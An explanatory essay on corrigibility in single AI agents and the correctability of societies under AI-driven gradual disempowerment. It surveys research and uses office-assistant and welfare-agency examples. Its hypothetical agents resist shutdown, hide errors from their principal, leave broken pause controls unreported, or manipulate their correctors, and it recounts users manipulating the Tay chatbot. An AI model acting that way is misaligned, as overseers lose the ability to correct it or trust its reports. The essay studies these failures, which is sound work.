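# Corrigibility in single AI agents and the correctability of whole societies

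## Corrigibility in one agent, and the claim that a society can lose it

AI safety researchers call an AI agent corrigible if it lets people correct it, whether by changing its goals or by shutting it down. An agent here is software that pursues a goal by choosing its own actions, such as sending messages, spending money or running code. In 2025 another group of researchers argued that a whole society could lose a similar property. Its economy, government and culture, they said, could come to run in ways that its people do not want and can no longer change, even if every machine in it obeys its operator.

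### The four conditions

The word "corrigibility" entered the field through *Corrigibility*, a short workshop paper by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015). Three of them worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, and the fourth was at Oxford. MIRI released the paper in October 2014 with an announcement, *New paper* (2014), and the team presented it at a workshop the following January. They began with the fact that when developers find a bug in ordinary software, they can stop the program and rewrite it as they please. Soares and colleagues doubted that this would stay true of very capable agents, because replacing an agent's goal usually makes it do worse by its present one, which gives it a reason to prevent the change. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes how much this reasoning proves about catastrophe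 but adopts their account of what corrigibility requires.

That account consists of four minimum conditions, which are easier to follow with an example. Suppose a small company uses an AI agent as its office assistant. The assistant reads the mail, keeps the calendar, orders supplies and pays invoices, and it answers to the office manager. She is its principal, the person whom an agent serves and who keeps the power to correct it. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025), which proposes making AI models safe by training them for corrigibility, uses "principal" in this sense.

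A corrigible agent must at least tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably assist them. If the assistant starts paying some invoices twice and the manager suspends it, it must stop. Preferably, it also gives her a list of the payments already under way, so that the suspension itself does no damage.

A corrigible agent must also not deceive or manipulate the people who might correct it. The assistant may not leave the double payments out of its weekly report or frighten the manager with stories about what will happen to the payroll without it. Soares and colleagues thought early research should focus on this requirement. They considered adding a penalty for deception to the agent's goal, but rejected the idea because the agent would still have a motive to mislead. It would gain by finding a way to sway its principal that the designers' definition of deception missed. They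 compared the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. They wanted a design in which the motive to mislead never arises.

A corrigible agent also tends to repair safeguards when they break, or at least reports the fault. Suppose a software update disconnects the pause button on the manager's screen. If the assistant notices and carries on with the mail without fixing or reporting the fault, it falls short of corrigibility, even though it has resisted no order and told no lie.

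Finally, the agent must preserve people's ability to correct it when it modifies itself or creates new agents. The office assistant might set up a helper to chase unpaid bills. If the pause button stops the assistant but the helper keeps writing to customers, the manager has lost part of her control, even though neither agent refused an instruction. Soares and colleagues therefore allow a corrigible agent to create only corrigible agents.

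The 2015 paper also has a separate list of five formal criteria for a narrower problem, that of an agent with a shutdown button. Later authors sometimes use "corrigibility" to mean those five criteria. Soares and colleagues found no design that met all five and described the problem as wide open.

### Why a corrigible agent need not be a good one

None of the four conditions concerns the agent's goal. An office assistant with a foolish goal, such as holding as many meetings as possible, is corrigible if the manager can stop it and it doesn't hinder or mislead her. But an assistant that understands the company's interests very well is incorrigible if it blocks its own suspension, even when it is right that the suspension will cost the company money.

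An agent that is uncertain about its own goal has a reason to listen to people, but that does not necessarily make it corrigible. Soares and colleagues show this with a deliberately crude example. Designers build an agent to maximise the inner satisfaction of all humans and leave it to find out what satisfies them. They assume that if it does something alarming, they can simply express their dissatisfaction. The agent would learn from people whether, for instance, opiates or stimulants please them more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop the drugging. The designers' mistake is in their formula for what counts as good, and the agent is uncertain only about how to satisfy that formula.

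Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, also proves this separation in a small model, where an assistant can carry out an action, wait for a human to allow or forbid it, or switch itself off. Some ways of behaving meet the criteria for corrigibility but leave the human worse off on average, while others break the criteria but leave the human better off. For example, an assistant that always waits for permission will do harm if the human permits harmful things. For one particular design, Nayebi proves that the human does not lose on average by using the assistant, given two assumptions. The human must forbid the action whenever it looks worse than switching off, and switching off must not itself be harmful on average.

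So the value of a corrigible agent depends heavily on who can correct it. The impact statement of *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), a paper on constructing AI goals that accept updates, warns that corrigibility allows someone to move an AI's goal away from one that benefits society broadly and towards one that serves limited private interests. The paper therefore asks for care over who may make updates and which updates they may make. The manager who can tell the office assistant to stop paying invoices twice can also tell it to pay her brother's firm first, and its corrigibility does nothing to prevent that.

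### Christiano's broader sense

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the word a wider meaning in an essay also called *Corrigibility* (2017). He wrote that he would like to build AI systems that help him find out whether he built the right AI and correct his mistakes. They should also keep him informed about what they do, help him make better decisions and clarify his preferences, help him acquire resources and stay in effective control of them, and make sure that his AI systems continue to do all this. He calls anything with these properties corrigible in the broadest possible sense. On this reading, the office assistant should do more than let the manager pause it. It would tell her without being asked that a supplier had raised its prices, set out her options in a form she can judge, and leave her in control of the bank account.

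Christiano also claimed that an agent with a slightly wrong picture of its overseer's preferences can still correctly predict that the overseer would want the picture improved. The agent then helps to improve it, and builds successors that do the same. Designers therefore need only get close enough, and the agent's own behaviour brings it closer. Christiano calls this a broad basin of attraction, and compares it to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a stumble does little harm, rather than on a balance beam.

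He contrasts this with the approach of the 2015 paper, which looked for incentives that would give an agent no motive to resist shutdown. Christiano's agent turns off because its overseer prefers that it turn off, and he thinks this needs no special machinery. The essay is informal and opens with a warning that it rambles. Christiano grants that corrigibility acquired through learning cannot protect against failures in the learning. He gives a reason to expect small errors to shrink in an agent that is already nearly corrigible, but he does not say how close to corrigible the agent must be.

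One item on Christiano's list, remaining in effective control of resources, describes the person's position and has little to do with off switches. A person could lose that control while every machine she owns still turns off on request.

### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends that possibility from one person to everybody. It describes a slow loss, driven by many separate and often sensible decisions to let machines do what people used to do, rather than the more familiar story in which AI systems seize power abruptly. A peer-reviewed version, *Position* (2025), appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

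Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on how they define alignment. For a single agent, the word usually means that the agent pursues what its principal intends. They define it by how far a system satisfies what humans want, so they can apply it to an economy or a state as readily as to software. An economy is a collective of many people, organisations and AI systems that act on one another without one shared goal, and it has no principal or designer.

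The argument starts from the claim that large societal systems such as markets and governments currently serve people tolerably well, although nothing about the systems themselves guarantees this. People keep them in line partly through explicit actions, such as voting or choosing what to buy. The systems' dependence on people also keeps them in line, because nothing in them works without human labour and thought. A ministry needs officials who will carry out its orders, and a factory needs workers who do not walk out. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a large society without it.

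As AI takes over more of the work and the thinking, these systems depend less on people. Explicit acts such as voting and buying also lose influence, because the people behind them have less income and bargaining power. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, as when a business profits from habits its customers regret, and AI can pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff did. Because the systems depend on one another, drift in one worsens drift in the rest. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, so they have lost control in the ordinary sense of setting goals and achieving them. In the extreme case, they could no longer secure their own survival.

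The paper traces the process through the economy, culture and the state. It puts consumer spending at about 70 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) in the United States, so what households want shapes much of what firms produce. It also reports that labour has received about 60 percent of income for more than a century. Wages pay for much of the consumption, so if AI did most of the work, households would lose their earnings and, with them, much of their influence over production.

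Recent American data make the second figure look less steady than it sounds. Popular Information's *a new low for american workers* cites a labour share of 52.8 percent for the second quarter of 2026, down from 63.9 percent in early 2000 and the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics began the series in 1947. The article describes this as a share of GDP, but it appears to be the share for the nonfarm business sector, a narrower measure. Indeed Hiring Lab puts that sector's share at 65 percent in the early 1950s and 54.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026. On these numbers, the share was only about a point lower in 2000 than in the early 1950s, and it has fallen about eleven points since. *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), from the St. Louis Fed's FRED database, shows the share lower than a year earlier in every quarter from the third of 2025 to the third of 2026.

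Kulveit and colleagues use a different measure, so the two sets of figures do not directly conflict, but labour's position in the United States can no longer safely be called "stable". The decline does not confirm their argument either. It began long before AI agents could do office work, and it has moved money and influence from workers to business owners and investors, who are also people. Their argument requires production that people no longer control at all.

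Until recently, culture also depended on people to invent and pass on every story, song and political slogan, and a way of life that ruined its followers tended to die out. AI systems can now write, recommend and converse, with people and with one another, so ideas can spread without that check. States have needed citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and so have had to bargain with them. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies and used AI for administration and defence would have less reason to represent its citizens.

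People could use one of these systems to rescue another, for instance by voting for laws that protect human work, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy also influences politics. Firms that gain by replacing people can spend their growing wealth on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, and the favorable laws that result make them richer still. This can happen even if every AI system follows the goals its operator gave it.

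They conclude that the loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible, and they count a permanent loss of this kind as an existential catastrophe. It could be irreversible because the remedies depend on the same influence. A strike works if the strikers' absence hurts, and an election works if the state still has reason to act on the result. People who noticed the drift late might find that these remedies no longer worked.

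This argument describes a mechanism and has not been tested by experiment. Its weakest step is the inference that a system that does not need people will not serve them. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many states treat them well, in part because they vote. If laws and voting rights can protect people who do not work, they might also protect a whole population that does not. Defenders of the argument can reply that pensioners live among working adults who have parents and expect to grow old, and that no country has yet reached the point where hardly anyone's labour matters. The disagreement is therefore about whether explicit powers such as the vote can survive on their own, and no historical case clearly settles it.

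### From one agent to a society

If a society can gradually lose the ability to correct its course without any machine disobeying, then in principle every machine involved could meet all four conditions in the 2015 paper "Corrigibility". Thousands of managers could each have an office assistant that stops when told, and still be unable to change the combined effects of their assistants, competitors and customers. This inference draws on both ideas, but neither depends on it.

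Recent papers have begun to apply the language of correction beyond the single agent. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) describes "philosophical corrigibility", a civic skill by which individual citizens hold beliefs firmly enough to act on while staying open to revising them. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) proposes correctability instead of perfection as the proper aim for AI systems, meaning that a system under human oversight can detect and repair its own misalignments. Like corrigibility in a single agent, correctability does not guarantee good outcomes, only that people can recognise bad ones and deal with them. It still assumes that the overseers stand outside the system.

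A society has no outside manager who can correct it or shut it down. Its people would have to correct it from within, through institutions that may have drifted along with the rest of it. How much of what researchers have learned about keeping a single agent correctable still applies to a society?

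## Choosing what lost correctability should define

How far the methods for single agents carry over to a society depends on what counts as failure in a society. Failure is easy to describe for the office assistant, which might pay an invoice twice or keep running after the manager suspends it. The counterpart in a society is structural misalignment, in which the economy, institutions and AI systems together work against what people want, even if no single system is at fault. This definition doesn't specify what would show that a society has reached this state, and there are at least three ways to make it more precise.

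Suppose a country lets AI systems match workers to jobs, set rents in public housing and decide who receives benefits. On an outcome definition, the country is misaligned if its people do not get what they want, for instance because rent takes half their wages. On a correctability definition, it is misaligned if its people have lost correctability, the ability to notice that their society's course is bad, decide on another and bring it about. This could happen even if rents were low, for instance if no vote, lawsuit or protest could change how the system sets them. On a combined definition, the country is misaligned only if its people are both badly served and unable to change this.

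The outcome definition is closest to the ordinary sense of alignment and to the way Kulveit and colleagues use the word in "Gradual Disempowerment". It also follows what people suffer from, since a family that can't pay its rent has a complaint whether or not parliament could lower the rent. The correctability definition can give an early warning, because people can lose the ability to change course while life is still good. It also doesn't require people to agree on what a good society looks like before they ask whether they could change the one they have. The combined definition fits the catastrophe that Kulveit and colleagues fear and raises few false alarms, but once a society meets both conditions, its people can no longer act on the diagnosis.

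### Control as setting and achieving goals

Anyone who prefers the correctability definition has to explain what people lose. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) give a detailed account in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They observe that writers on AI "loss of control" rarely define control, and usually mean that people can no longer constrain some AI system. They ask instead whether people can still get the things they care about, such as a reliable supply of food.

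Their definition of control requires being able to choose realistic goals and then reach them reliably. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that someone desires. Goals that need no action do not count, so nobody controls the sunrise, because the sun would rise anyway. A person who plans to live on lottery winnings is not in control either, because luck is not reliable.

Chin and colleagues call whatever sets the goals the entity, and whatever the entity uses to achieve them the system. A person who sets a thermostat is separate from the device that holds the temperature, but in a country the entity and the system overlap. The United States chose the goal of putting a man on the moon and pursued it through a programme that employed up to 400,000 people, so part of the country that chose the goal also did the work. In these terms, the office manager is an entity and the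 assistant belongs to her system, so she can replace the assistant without replacing herself, whereas citizens who try to correct their society are part of what they are correcting.

A system can also contain smaller entities with goals of their own. A delivery company chooses the routes, but the drivers decide how to drive, and one may steal the parcels. Chin and colleagues also count AI systems as entities if their behavior is sufficiently goal-directed, whether or not they are conscious.

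An entity in control meets four requirements, which the paper calls aspects of control. It must be able to set goals and reset them when circumstances change. Its system needs a working control loop, a repeating cycle of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. The system also needs requisite variety, cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby's term for enough capacity to deal with the disturbances it meets. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does a powerful heater whose owner has capped its output to save fuel. The goals of the parts must also fit the goals of the whole well enough. If one manager tries to serve the company by dismissing staff and another by hiring, they cancel each other's work.

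A country that wants to change how an AI system sets its rents needs four things. Tenants' complaints have to reach somebody who can tell a pattern from a few unlucky cases. Parliament has to agree on a new rule. The housing ministry needs staff who can rewrite or replace the system, and other systems must not raise fees to recover what the new rule takes off the rent. Noticing a bad course corresponds to sensing, choosing another corresponds to resetting goals, and carrying it out takes intervention, capacity and parts that work toward roughly the same goals. Correctability is therefore close to control in Chin and colleagues' sense, applied to the course of a whole society. They come close to saying this when they describe control at the scale of humanity as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future.

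Goal-setting can fail in several ways. A patient in a coma cannot set any goals. A parliament that deadlocks over one bill but passes others has lost the ability to set goals in one area. An entity may also be unable to change a goal it already has. Chin and colleagues illustrate this with a tourist who meets heavy traffic on the way to the airport. He can save the holiday by changing his route or rebooking, but if he rigidly keeps to his plan, he misses the flight and loses the holiday.

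They add that failing to change a goal is not always a loss of control, because someone can keep firm control over a goal that is no longer desirable. In that case, the control that is lost is over the higher goal that the old one used to serve. A country with excellent sensing and plenty of engineers might go on meeting its yearly target for new roads, and so appear to be in control, long after its people had begun to want something else.

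Losing control does not always cause harm, either. A comatose patient may not suffer, and people in a room with a broken thermostat may not freeze. Chin and colleagues regard partial losses as ordinary (people miss trains, governments lose elections) and care mainly about whether an entity can recover from them. They also describe a trade-off between alignment and variety, since rules that keep the parts aligned usually limit what those parts can do when something unexpected happens. This suggests that a society whose institutions and AI systems are closely tuned to one set of wants could have very good outcomes for a while but cope badly when those wants change. A society could therefore have good outcomes without being able to change course, which is a reason to keep the outcome and correctability definitions separate, though not yet a reason to prefer one.

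### Whether people's wants give a fixed target

Applying the outcome definition requires saying what people want and comparing it with what they get. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that for AI systems both steps are less simple than they look.

Großmann first considers inferring misalignment from bad results. "Misalignment" can mean that a system departs from a target fixed beforehand, or that it causes harm. If people infer misalignment from harm, they can call almost any bad consequence unintended afterwards, and the claim that a system was misaligned becomes very hard to refute. Großmann compares this with negligence law, where courts judge an act by what the person could have known at the time. His example is an AI system that invents the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. The system does what its developers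 want, given the intentions and knowledge of the time. If transformers later contributed to severe harm, anyone who judged by consequences would have to call the old system misaligned, and there is no obvious date at which to stop judging.

The point carries over to societies fairly easily. A failed harvest or a war in a neighboring country can leave people badly off even if every institution works in their interest, and an oil discovery can keep them comfortable while their institutions decay.

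Großmann also denies that human values supply a single, fixed target. People disagree about what it should be. He cites work by Eckersley that uses impossibility results from social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, to show that no single objective satisfies every reasonable requirement. Even where people agree on the kind of target, their behaviour is incomplete evidence of what they want, and nobody knows all the consequences of an action. Großmann imagines an AI system that helps a drug company improve a protein interaction, which later turns out to resemble one that a dangerous new pathogen relies on. Help that seemed harmless would then look undesirable because of a fact nobody knew at the time.

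The target also changes over time. Views on gender, sexuality and acceptable speech have changed within decades, and AI systems may cause some of the next changes, an effect Großmann calls performative target shift. For instance, people who deal with AI systems every day may become more willing to accept AI systems that act on their own, and would then judge those systems by a standard the systems had helped create. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) reaches a similar view on different grounds, holding that humanity's best interests are neither well defined nor internally consistent, and that promoting the interests of one segment of society often harms others.

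If nobody can state the target, a definition that doesn't need one looks attractive. Großmann does not propose such a definition. He recommends that developers and institutions keep monitoring the effects of AI, respond quickly when harm appears and make societies more resilient. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) comes closer, because it redefines AI alignment as the problem of extending society's self-correcting capacity without allowing AI to dominate it. It argues that, historically, societies have stayed able to correct themselves because many different people could detect different errors, and no single authority or measure of progress decided which errors counted.

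However, Großmann's argument helps the correctability definition less than it first seems to, because correctability needs specifying too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could end or disempower humanity, scores human influence on a scale from 0 to 1 and concedes that the score depends on judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. If nine in ten adults in a country could change its rent system, but the rest, migrant workers without a vote, could not, then whether that country is correctable would be partly a moral question.

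Großmann makes a parallel objection to Gabriel and Keeling, who propose aligning AI with principles that come from a fair process. He finds this more plausible than aligning AI with a single correct set of values, but replies that it shifts the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) adds that agreeing on a procedure does not remove the other sources of misalignment. Both points count against treating a society as correctable just because it holds regular elections.

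Correctability stands up better to Großmann's criticism in one respect. People can set a criterion for it in advance, for example that a majority of voters could have the rent system replaced within two years. Landlords and tenants could both accept this criterion even if they want opposite things from the system. But outcomes will not show whether a society meets it. If a country has kept the same rent system for twenty years, its people may be unable to change it or may simply like it, and distinguishing the two takes other evidence.

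### Popper's test

Political philosophy has an older criterion of this type. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper replaced the traditional question of who should rule with the question of how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. He divided governments into those that the ruled can get rid of without bloodshed, for example through general elections, and those that they can remove only by a successful revolution. People can apply this test without a theory of good government. In effect, Popper ranked correctability above outcomes. He accepted that a democracy may adopt bad policies, but thought it better to live with a bad policy that people can still work to change peacefully than to submit to a tyranny, however wise or benevolent.

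Chin and colleagues include something similar under requisite variety. They write that a democratic society needs enough capacity to correct its own mistakes, and that it might no longer count as democratic if its elections were too far apart or if it had no way to remove leaders mid-term when they threatened its foundations.

A society that relies on AI could pass Popper's test and still have lost correctability, because the test concerns the people in office. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how this might happen. Once advanced AI systems allocate resources to whatever is most salient, human deliberation starts to seem wasteful because it is slow. Each time the process bypasses people, institutions lose some of their capacity to judge, until hardly anyone has the expertise or standing to contest a decision. People keep their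 votes and formal authority but no longer hold the power. This causal chain is proposed and has not been observed, but it is easy to picture in the country with the automated rents, where voters could dismiss the housing minister every four years and each new minister would find that nobody in the ministry understands the rent system.

American history raises a different doubt about tests based only on whether rulers can lose office. From 1789 to 1865 the United States would have passed such a test, because voters could replace their presidents and representatives peacefully. Yet slavery remained lawful in much of the country throughout those years, and it took a civil war to end it. Enslaved people, whom slavery harmed most, had no vote.

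### Four societies

A single agent, such as the office assistant, can be corrigible without being aligned, or vice versa. If the same is true of societies, then a society should be able to have good or bad outcomes whether it has kept or lost its correctability. The four imaginary countries below all use AI systems for housing, benefits and job placement.

| | People can change course | People cannot change course |
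|---|---|---|
| **People mostly get what they want** | Rents are fair. Parliament replaced the rent system two years ago after complaints. *Misaligned on none of the definitions.* | Rents are low and incomes generous, but no electorate, court or ministry could alter the systems. *Misaligned on the correctability definition only.* |
| **People mostly do not get what they want** | The systems overcharge tenants and place workers badly. Voters know it, and a new government is replacing them. *Misaligned on the outcome definition only.* | Tenants and workers fare just as badly. Complaints go nowhere, and no government has been able to replace the systems. *Misaligned on all three definitions.* |

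The contented country that cannot change is the hardest to judge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that people might stay numerous and materially prosperous while permanently losing meaningful influence over where civilisation goes. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost every realistic means of restoring their influence, so a country that has delegated a great deal but could take it back does not qualify. Some people might choose this state knowingly. Chin and colleagues describe "AI successionists", who would accept or welcome AI as humanity's successor, and they worry that an ideology of giving up goal-setting to AI could gain followers. People in the contented country have no complaint until they change their minds, or until the systems change and the benefits shrink.

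Chin and colleagues give a real example of a society, in this case all of humanity, that was doing badly in one respect but could still correct itself. People detected that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were thinning the ozone layer, collectively decided to ban them and carried out the ban, and the layer has gradually begun to recover.

All four combinations are therefore possible, as they are for an agent, but in a society the two properties are more entangled. The office manager who suffers from a bad assistant is a different party from the assistant, whereas the people who suffer from a society's bad course are also the ones who have to change it. Hardship can reduce their ability to do so. Similarly, in one of Chin and colleagues' examples, an unemployed person applies only for jobs far out of reach, becomes destitute and then struggles to pursue even modest goals. Correctability also affects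 hardship, since people who can notice a bad course, agree on another and bring it about are unlikely to stay badly off for decades. If they do, either the cause is beyond anyone's power, or they disagree about the remedy, or those who suffer are not those who can act, as with slavery in the United States.

### What the correctability definition gives up

If misalignment were defined as the absence of correctability, a society that could correct itself would have no misalignment to correct. The country that is replacing its bad rent system would count as having been aligned all along. Yet its voters had to conclude that something was wrong before they could use their ability to change it, and they needed a word for what was wrong. The definition of correctability also depends on such a judgement, because it refers to noticing that a course is *bad*.

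The definition also gives the same label to the contented country and the miserable one if neither can change, although people in the miserable one are suffering now. And it removes the distinction between "correctable" and "aligned", which researchers on single agents rely on. Nayebi's result that some corrigible behavior leaves the human worse off has no counterpart for societies if the two words mean the same thing.

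Defenders of the definition reply that nobody can state any other target for a collective, because nobody can speak for a nation the way the office manager can tell her assistant what she wants. Hanazawa makes a similar argument in *Lessons from the Invention of Law*, an essay written in dialogue with an AI model. Hanazawa holds that people can never finally settle what is right or what is wrong, and that law has lasted because it keeps each era's provisional answers open to change. The essay therefore proposes correctability as a provisional principle that liberals, religious conservatives and utilitarians all have reason to accept, because anyone who loses the ability to correct a society also loses the means of defending every other value. Hanazawa admits that adopting the principle is itself a value judgement, and distinguishes the principle from research on the corrigibility of single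 AI systems.

The appeal to a shared interest is persuasive, even to someone who thinks that some values are simply right. It is a reason to protect correctability, but it doesn't show that losing correctability is the only way a society can go wrong.

The claim that no other target exists is also too strong. Großmann grants that people can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, and societies set many such objectives. Citizens can agree beforehand that tap water should not make them ill, or that benefits should reach the people legally entitled to them, without sharing a theory of the good life. Großmann's argument about moving targets was also originally about AI systems. If a moving target were reason enough to redefine misalignment for a society, it would be reason enough for the office assistant too, whose manager may change her mind every week. Yet an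 assistant that orders ten thousand staplers is doing its job badly, even if it stops as soon as she tells it to.

It is more useful to define structural misalignment and correctability separately. Structural misalignment can describe a society whose arrangements work against what its people want, judged where possible by aims they stated beforehand, and correctability can describe their ability to change those arrangements. When people disagree about the aims, it is uncertain whether the society is misaligned, but they may still agree on whether they could change course. For someone deciding how far a society should go on relying on AI, lost correctability is usually the more serious finding, because people who are badly off can still repair their situation if they remain able to change course. The finding may differ between groups in one country. For example, tenants who can vote and migrant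 workers who cannot may live under the same rent system but belong in different columns of the table.

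## Naming who corrects, and whether the system shapes them

In the country with the automated rents, the correctors (people entitled to order a correction) include tenants who can vote but not migrant workers without a vote. Research on single agents seldom has to work out who the correctors are, because whoever builds the agent, or their employer, is entitled to alter it. In the 2015 definition of corrigibility, which *Human Control* (2023) quotes, the agent tolerates or assists "many forms of outside correction" by its programmers. Thorstad replaces the shutdown button with a more general shutdown request, but someone still has to make the request. The examples in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* have one principal, who may order the agent to shut down while it is painting the principal's car.

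The theory of corrigibility assumes a unified corrector outside the agent. But a society's correctors are millions of people who disagree, and they get their wages, their news and their children's schooling from the arrangements they might want to correct.

### Corrector, thing corrected and route

Chin and colleagues distinguish between an entity and its system. Using this distinction, one can write down for any society who the correctors are, what each may change, and how an order reaches its target. Suppose a country's welfare agency runs largely on an AI system that assesses claims, stops payments and drafts the agency's reports.

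| Corrector | What they may change | Route | Where AI enters the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant | The decision on her own payment | Appeal to a tribunal | The system writes the reasons for refusal, which her appeal has to answer |
| Caseworker | Any decision she opens | Override in the case file | The system selects the cases she sees and recommends an answer |
| Minister | The agency's rules | Instruction to the agency's head | The system compiles the error figures and drafts the options |
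| Parliament | The law and the budget | Vote on a bill | Members rely on the minister's figures |
| Voters | Who sits in parliament | Election | Other AI systems rank the news and answer questions about welfare |

The exercise requires some precision about what is being corrected. If claimants are angry about an income limit set by law, replacing the software will not help them, and only the last two rows of the table matter.

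The exercise also shows where a route of correction depends on the system it is supposed to correct. A minister who learns about wrongful refusals only from figures the system compiles will learn only of the errors the system can recognise. A claimant who receives a vague reason has little to appeal against. Both can happen without anyone in the agency resisting an order.

### A parliament that reverses itself

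The table gives parliament a single row, as if it were one person. Suppose its members must decide how the agency handles claims. The AI system could keep deciding alone, a caseworker could check every refusal, or the agency could stop assessing people and pay the same flat sum to everyone who applies. The members fall into three equal groups.

| Members who mainly want | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
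|---|---|---|---|
| Low spending | System alone | Caseworker check | Flat sum |
| No wrongful refusals | Caseworker check | Flat sum | System alone |
| Fast payment | Flat sum | System alone | Caseworker check |

Each ranking is reasonable. The flat sum costs most because it goes to everybody, for instance, and the caseworker's check is slow.

Parliament now votes on two options at a time. The flat sum beats the system alone, because only the low spenders object. The caseworker check then beats the flat sum, because only the members who want fast payment object. Finally, the system alone beats the caseworker check, because only the members who fear wrongful refusals object. After three votes, each won by two to one, the agency is back where it started, though nobody has changed their mind. Social choice theorists call this a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician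 who described it.

Parliament eventually stops voting, and the order of the votes then decides the outcome. If the speaker first puts the system alone against the caseworker check and then puts the winner against the flat sum, the flat sum wins. Whichever option enters last wins, so a speaker who favours caseworker checks can get them by saving them for the final vote.

Members can resist by voting against their real preferences. When the flat sum comes last, voting sincerely would give the low spenders the result they like least. If they instead back the caseworker check in the first vote, it wins and then beats the flat sum, which gives them their second choice. But a speaker who expects everyone to vote strategically can still get any of the three results by choosing the right order.

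Not every disagreement produces a cycle. If every member liked an option less the further its cost was from that of their favourite, one option would beat both of the others. The cycle arises here because the members who want fast payment like the middle-priced option least. A society's correctors may therefore have a clear collective preference on some questions and a cycle on others.

### What a corrigible agent should do with the orders

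A corrigible agency that received these votes one after another would face a problem that philosophers have begun to discuss in a simpler form. *Why should corrigible agents favor the present* describes a principal who tells an agent on Monday to buy apples every week, and on Tuesday to buy oranges instead. The essay concludes that the agent must eventually follow the later of two contradictory orders, because the principal must keep the ability to correct it.

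The essay also considers an agent that gives every past order equal weight. If the principal had asked for apples on 364 days and then wanted oranges, she would have to ask for oranges about as many times before the agent switched. The essay rejects this agent as incorrigible. It accepts some delay before a new order takes effect, but finds no clear point at which the delay becomes too long.

By this standard the agency should obey each vote in turn, so claimants would live under three schemes in quick succession. A waiting period would slow the cycle without ending it. The agency may not average the votes either, because that would make old majorities increasingly hard to overrule.

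*AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents know when not to act, includes orders that conflict at the same moment. Under its criteria, an agent facing contradictory constraints should identify the contradiction, explain why it cannot satisfy every constraint and ask for clarification. An agent fails if it settles the conflict by itself without telling the user.

This advice suits an office, where a director can decide between two managers. Only the voters are above parliament, and they may be divided in the same way. Asking parliament for clarification only produces another vote whose result depends on the order of the options. At most, the agency could usefully tell all the members, not only the speaker, that the new order reverses an earlier one and that a majority prefers a third option to it. Chin and colleagues count a group's failure to agree on its goals as a loss of control,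 so a parliament could lose control in this way while its agency obeyed every order.

People can also mislead an agent that learns their wishes from their behaviour, without waiting for votes. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies a machine that watches several people act, infers what each wants and tries to maximise their combined benefit. The paper applies a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, which implies, roughly, that any method of collective decision can reward people for misrepresenting their wishes, unless one person dictates or only two outcomes are possible. For one common learning method, it shows that a person can quickly compute how to exaggerate so that the machine serves them at the others' expense. It cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Pranksters took less than a day to teach Tay to make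 racist comments.

The proposed remedy is to learn from actions that have consequences for the people who take them. For example, someone who pretends to love a dish by eating it every day has to put up with eating it. In a vote among three people with three options, a third of the possible preferences were open to manipulation when voters cared only about the machine's later choice, but only a ninth were when voters cared equally about that choice and the direct consequences of their own action. This protection depends on people still doing a good part of the work themselves. It would be weak in an agency that AI runs almost entirely, because claimants and caseworkers would mostly be telling the system what they want.

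The minister's row in the table shows a more direct problem. If the agency's own system drafts the list of options, the thing parliament wants to correct helps set the agenda.

### Manipulation without a manipulator

One of the 2015 conditions forbids a corrigible agent to manipulate or deceive its corrector. Even for one agent and one person, it is hard to say what this rules out. *The limits of corrigibility* (Armstrong, 2018) describes a billionaire who asks his valet for the family photo albums while he decides how to divide his money among his grandnephews. The valet can change the will by placing flattering pictures of one nephew on top. Showing a representative selection seems honest. But if the billionaire instead wants to give to charity and asks what makes a charity good, nearly any answer will shape his values.

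Armstrong concludes that no list of forbidden methods can define manipulation, because a sufficiently skilled adviser could reach the same result with gentle, agreeable methods. One would instead have to compare what the person came to believe with some idealised version of what they should have believed. That requires knowing the person's true values, which is the problem corrigibility was supposed to avoid.

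In a comment on Armstrong's post, Christiano proposed to address this by asking the AI what it is trying to achieve. If it admits that it wants to change the person's beliefs, the person can tell it to stop. If it hides this, it has to keep up an elaborate set of lies, which is a far more blatant failure. Wei Dai replied that an AI with a slightly biased grasp of moral philosophy could answer every question honestly and still talk its user into something wrong. He also asked whether the agent should answer to the user as she was at the start or as she is now. Christiano chose the current user, and Dai objected that the agent can then move the target it is supposed to approach.

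Christiano's test requires someone whose purpose can be examined, and a collective may have no such person. Suppose a news app ranks stories by how long people read them, and stories about welfare cheats hold their attention. A chatbot that draws on recent news then mentions fraud when people ask about benefits. An assistant that drafts policy options for ministers takes account of what is popular. Voters come to think fraud is common and elect a government that tells the benefits agency to refuse more claims. Each operator could truthfully say that it was trying to interest, inform or assist people, but the collective has still shaped its own corrector.

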